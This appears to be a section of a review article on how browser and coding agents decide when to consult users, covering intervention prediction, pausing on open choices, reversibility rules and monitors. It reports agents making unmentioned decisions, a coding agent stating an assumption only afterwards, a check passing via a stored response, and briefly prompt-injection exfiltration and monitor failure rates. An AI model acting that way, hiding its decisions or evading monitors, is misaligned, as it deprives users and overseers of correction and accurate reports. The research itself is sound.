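The browser products ask about kinds of action their makers listed in advance. Several research systems instead try to work out during the task whether the user would want to be consulted. They look for signs that the user is about to step in, choices the request left open, actions the user couldn't undo, or important decisions the agent hasn't mentioned. None of them reliably picks the right moments to ask.

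### Predicting when the user will step in

CowCorpus, the dataset behind *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, contains 400 browsing sessions with over 4,200 actions by people and CowPilot's agent. Twenty people each did ten set tasks, such as comparing the mileage of two used cars, and ten of their own choice. They could attempt a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so the sessions may have gone more smoothly than ordinary use.

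The researchers measured how often each person stepped in, how many actions they took relative to the agent, how late in the task they acted, and how often they gave control back. A clustering algorithm then sorted the participants into four styles:

- Hands-off users rarely or never stepped in.
- Takeover users stepped in seldom and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.
- Hands-on users stepped in often, usually late, and took turns with the agent.
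- Collaborative users stepped in earlier, made short corrections and gave control back.

The researchers told the algorithm to form four groups, so the result doesn't show that exactly four styles exist.

They then trained two open models, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, to predict interventions. Before each agent action, the model receives the task history, the current page and the proposed action, and outputs either "ask the user" or "continue". In training, the correct answer is "ask" if the person stepped in at that point in the recorded session and "continue" if they didn't. The training set had 1,247 steps and the test set had 251. People had stepped in at about one in seven of the test steps. The researchers left out the hands-off users because they had supplied no interventions.

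Training raised step accuracy, the share of steps at which the model correctly predicts whether the person steps in, from 23.9% to 85.3% for Gemma and from 18.3% to 81.7% for LLaVA. The reported improvement of 61.4–63.4% is in percentage points. But a rule that never asks also scores 85.3%, because people let most steps pass. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Model or rule | Step accuracy | Questions in 251 steps | Interventions predicted, of 37 |
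|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Always ask | 14.7% | 251 | 37 |
| Gemma before training | 23.9% | 222 | 34 |
| Gemma after training | 85.3% | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and told to reason | 64.1% | 95 | 21 |

Before training, Gemma asked at almost every step, so most of the gain from training came from asking less. After training, it asked 16 questions, half of them at steps where a person had intervened, but it missed 29 of the 37 interventions. Gemini, without special training, predicted 13 more interventions but asked 79 more questions. At 8 cents for a ten-second check, those extra questions cost about $6.30, or roughly 50 cents for each additional intervention predicted. If a missed intervention usually costs the user more than that, Gemini is the better choice despite its lower accuracy.

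A second measure, the Perfect Timing Score, gives credit for asking at the exact step where the person intervened. It deducts points for needless questions before that step, and the deduction grows with the square of the number of steps by which they were early. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained Gemma scored 0.303, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.293 without that training.

For a live study, the researchers built PlowPilot, a version of CowPilot that asks only when a trained model predicts that the user will intervene. The paper's abstract reports a 26.5% rise in perceived usefulness, while its results section reports a 36.8% rise in average ratings over six questions. The ratings came from 16 people, four of whom had taken part in the original sessions. Their agreement that the agent had made them faster than working alone rose from 4.05 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

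The researchers compared these ratings with those that the original 20 participants had given CowPilot, and 12 of the 16 people had never used the older version. They didn't test an agent that never asked, which might have pleased people just as much, since the trained models ask so seldom. The ratings also don't show whether PlowPilot's users got better results or overlooked more mistakes.

### Pausing when the request leaves a choice open

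Some people in CowCorpus stepped in when they saw what the agent was choosing, because they had a preference they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste. Someone who can't see the page may never learn that there was a choice. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent for blind and low-vision people that pauses when it reaches such a choice.

In a preliminary study, four people used an existing agent, TaxyAI, for a week. It reported 484 tasks as complete, but only 189 were correct. In another 182, the agent had made a choice that the user hadn't specified. The request lacked a necessary detail, such as the date of a flight, in 107 of these, and several options fitted equally well in the other 75. When one participant wanted the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, the agent picked one of several at the same price and didn't mention the other flavors or their ratings.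 Later interviews about a few of these tasks found that participants had been unaware of the alternatives 95% of the time.

Morae adds a check before each action:

1. The agent first carries out any "critical" actions, which apply the user's own criteria or reveal information needed for a choice. Sorting the drinks by price is one.
2. The model writes questions about the task, such as whether several options fit or a detail is missing. It answers each with "yes", "no", "unanswerable" or "not important".
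3. If any answer is "yes", the agent pauses, provided it has enough information for the user to decide. If it doesn't, it gathers more first. If no answer is "yes", it goes on.

During a pause, Morae shows a small form that lists the options and any default values and works with a screen reader.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. A pause counted as correct only if it came at exactly the right step.

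| Method | Pauses that were correct | Needed pauses that the agent made | Success when a pause was needed | Success when none was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to pause when a preference is unclear | 60.0% | 18.6% | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| Questions before each action, without the first stage | 32.6% | 57.9% | 41.1% | 27.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 58.7% | 59.1% | 50.8% | 55.5% |
| Morae | 59.7% | 69.8% | 65.6% | 44.8% |

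The first stage makes a large difference. Without it, the agent often asked before sorting or filtering anything, when the user couldn't yet make a sensible choice. Even with it, Morae missed three in ten of the needed pauses, and two in five of its pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong step. Morae did worse than Operator on tasks that needed no pause, so its overall success rate was only slightly higher than Operator's (55.2% against 53.1%).

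Ten blind and low-vision people then tried nine tasks with each of three agents. They completed an average of 5.5 with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with TaxyAI, and with Morae they also made more choices that matched their preferences. All ten preferred Morae, although its pauses made it the slowest, at 129 seconds per task compared with 87 for Operator and 56 for TaxyAI. If these times are averages over all nine tasks, the time per completed task differed much less, at about 212 seconds with Morae, 200 with Operator and 193 with TaxyAI.

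The pauses may be only part of the reason Morae did better than Operator. Morae also played a sound for each action and gave instructions for the user's own screen reader, while Operator streamed pictures of a remote browser, which a screen reader can't read.

In the hotel example, the user asked for a room from July 4 but gave no check-out date, so Morae's method should pause at step 4. It should pause again at step 7 or 8 if several hotels or rooms fit equally well. An agent that asks only before risky actions would skip both questions. Morae's method isn't designed to catch the mistaken click on July 9, because the request is clear about the check-in date. The user could still notice the error at step 4 if the form for the check-out date also showed the selected check-in date.

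### Asking before steps that users can't undo

Another approach considers only how hard a mistake would be to repair, not what the user might prefer. Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026) suggest in *MAESTRO* that an assistant should ask before it commits the user to anything, and act alone only on steps the user can easily undo. The table applies this rule to the hotel booking.

| Steps | How the user could undo them | Question? |
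|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5: open the site, enter the city and dates, search | Change the entry and search again | No |
| 6 and 7: filter the results, open a hotel's page | Clear the filter, go back | No |
| 8: select a room | Select another | No |
| 9: fill in the guest's details | Delete them, unless the site has already received them | Yes |
| 10: book and pay | Cancel, if the rate allows it | Yes |

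These are the same two questions as under risk-gated confirmation in the first section, so the agent again clicks on July 9 without asking. Paying commits the user to every earlier choice, so the question before step 10 should cover the room and the cancellation terms as well as the dates and the price.

*Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for operating apps through their screens, adds a class of actions between reversible and irreversible. These "compensatable" actions have a lasting effect, but a second action can make up for it. Paying for a room with free cancellation is compensatable, while paying for a non-refundable one is irreversible. The button at step 10 may look the same in both cases, so the agent has to keep track of which rate it chose at step 8. Free cancellation helps only if the user notices the wrong date before the deadline. When a user wants to go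 back, the system's undo window marks the effects it can't reverse, so that the user doesn't assume everything will be restored.

Lee and colleagues proposed their rule after a study that did not test it. The study had 33 students book movie tickets with MAESTRO, a chat assistant that remembered their stated preferences and rearranged the options on the screen, for instance by hiding theaters without IMAX. It then suggested an option and asked them to confirm. Their final bookings broke fewer firm requirements than those made with an ordinary chat assistant (p = 0.047), and 26 of the 33 ranked a version of MAESTRO first. The success rate and the time taken didn't differ significantly. When used by voice, MAESTRO felt more burdensome, partly because people had to wait while it read its messages aloud.

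The tasks also required participants to go back two or three times, for example because the chosen showing had no adjacent seats. Changing the theater at that point means choosing the date, time and seats again, so an agent that classifies each action only as it takes it will underestimate how much work a later correction takes.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) implements a similar rule in software for agents that call programs directly instead of clicking on pages. It sorts calls into five classes, ranging from those that only read data to those that cannot be undone, such as messages to outsiders. A call counts as exactly restorable only if the earlier state is on record, the agent or user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Changing a date field on a booking site meets all three conditions, but a paid booking fails the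 third because the hotel has received it.

They applied the rule to recorded runs, which shows where it would have asked but not how anyone would have answered. On 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked 1,904 times. A simpler rule, which only distinguished reading from changing something, would have asked 1,895 times, so the finer classes did not reduce the number of questions. Both rules would have asked at only about 22% of the 8,761 calls, far less often than step-level confirmation, mostly because they don't ask before the agent reads something.

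The classes did better against prompt injection. Combined with a rule that treats sending data out as irreversible once the agent has read any data, they would have triggered a question to the user before the harmful action in all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace. The simpler rule would have done so in 18. All 11 extra cases depended on counting a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data.

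Classifying actions by whether they can be undone is a source of error. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the classifications, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 matched the original list and 67 were stricter. Some of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might already have seen a change. An agent asks needless questions if an action's class is too strict and skips necessary ones if it is too lenient. The right class can also depend on details that the agent doesn't know. In one browser setup that Waghmare and Sufi tested, reopening a closed tab restored the text in a plain text box but not in a more elaborate editor.

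A website's own "Are you sure?" box can't replace asking the user, because the agent can click it. *Affora* (2026), a study of how to design interfaces for agents, found that added confirmations required extra effort from computer-use agents, but it did not measure whether the confirmations improved safety.

### Finding decisions the user never saw

A decision can matter even if every step towards it was reversible. The agent may settle on a hotel far from the station because it is cheaper, and the user may see only the finished booking. A second model could monitor the agent and point out such decisions, together with the evidence. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models in this role on AgentMonBench, a benchmark of software engineering work. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

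- SpecGAP removes some requirements from the description of a program. The monitor has to find behavior that the program has but the description no longer settles.
- SilentSwap makes five changes to a program that contradict its description but pass the existing tests. The monitor has to find them.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions between developers and coding agents, cut off just before the developer objects to something. The monitor has to name the decision that needed the developer's confirmation and cite the evidence.

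FeedbackTrace comes closest to choosing when to ask. In one example, an agent's cleanup routine deletes saved data that the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues also built a tool that sorts a session's record into units, each linking what the user wanted, what the agent did and what it reported. With this tool, the best monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of FeedbackTrace sessions. To measure false alarms, the researchers gave three monitors 50 sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without one.

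| Monitor | Decisions flagged, raw record | False alarms, raw record | Decisions flagged, sorted record | False alarms, sorted record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm almost regardless of what had happened. Suppose one hotel booking in ten contains a decision worth showing to the user, and these rates carry over to web agents. In 100 bookings, Luna with the sorted record would flag nine of the ten that contain such a decision, but it would also raise about 76 false alarms, so its user would soon learn to dismiss them. GLM-5.3 would raise about 14 false alarms but miss five of the ten decisions.

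Longer records wouldn't solve this. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of the same three monitors and found that the monitor had the necessary evidence in every failed FeedbackTrace session and in roughly 70% to 80% of the failures in the other two parts. The monitors missed what this evidence meant, much like the people who missed errors in Magentic-UI's log. Newer models are already available and may do better.

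The tool can also work inside a coding agent and prompt it to check its own decisions. In one trial, OpenAI's Codex had to choose the best settings for a classifier, but the plan didn't specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases found) mattered more. Without the tool, Codex chose accuracy, let recall fall from 100% to 33%, and explained this assumption only afterwards. With the tool, it asked the user first. In another trial, a check of an online service had passed only because the program reused a stored response. With the tool, Codex found this and reported that the live connection was untested. The researchers tried only five such cases, with one run for each version, so the results illustrate what the tool can do but don't establish a success rate.

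### Learning from a user who has stopped reading

A model trained on past interventions learns to predict when users step in, which is not always when they should. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at one step in 50. A user who notices half of these mistakes steps in at 1% of steps, but if they tire and notice only one in ten, they step in at 0.2%. A model trained on the later sessions would predict a fifth as many interventions, although the agent is no more reliable. It would then ask for confirmation less often, and the user would miss even more mistakes.

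The CowCorpus paper avoided the extreme case by leaving out the hands-off users, and trained a separate version of LLaVA for each of the other three styles. Two of these versions predicted their own group best. The takeover group, however, had stepped in at only 11 of 131 steps, and the version trained on hands-on users predicted its behavior better than its own version did. Data from people who step in often may therefore also help predict the behavior of people who seldom do.

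Peng and colleagues want Morae to score each step and pause when the score passes a threshold, instead of making a yes-or-no choice about pausing. The threshold would be lower for payments, and the agent would adjust it for each user based on past interactions. If the agent treated quick approvals as a sign that the user wanted fewer pauses, it could end up pausing less because the user was tired. One participant asked for a setting to control how often the agent pauses, which would at least record a deliberate choice.

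FeedbackTrace has a related gap, because its examples come from objections that developers made and so can't include a bad decision that nobody noticed. A designer could reduce the problem by training on checked results, such as whether the booking had the right date.
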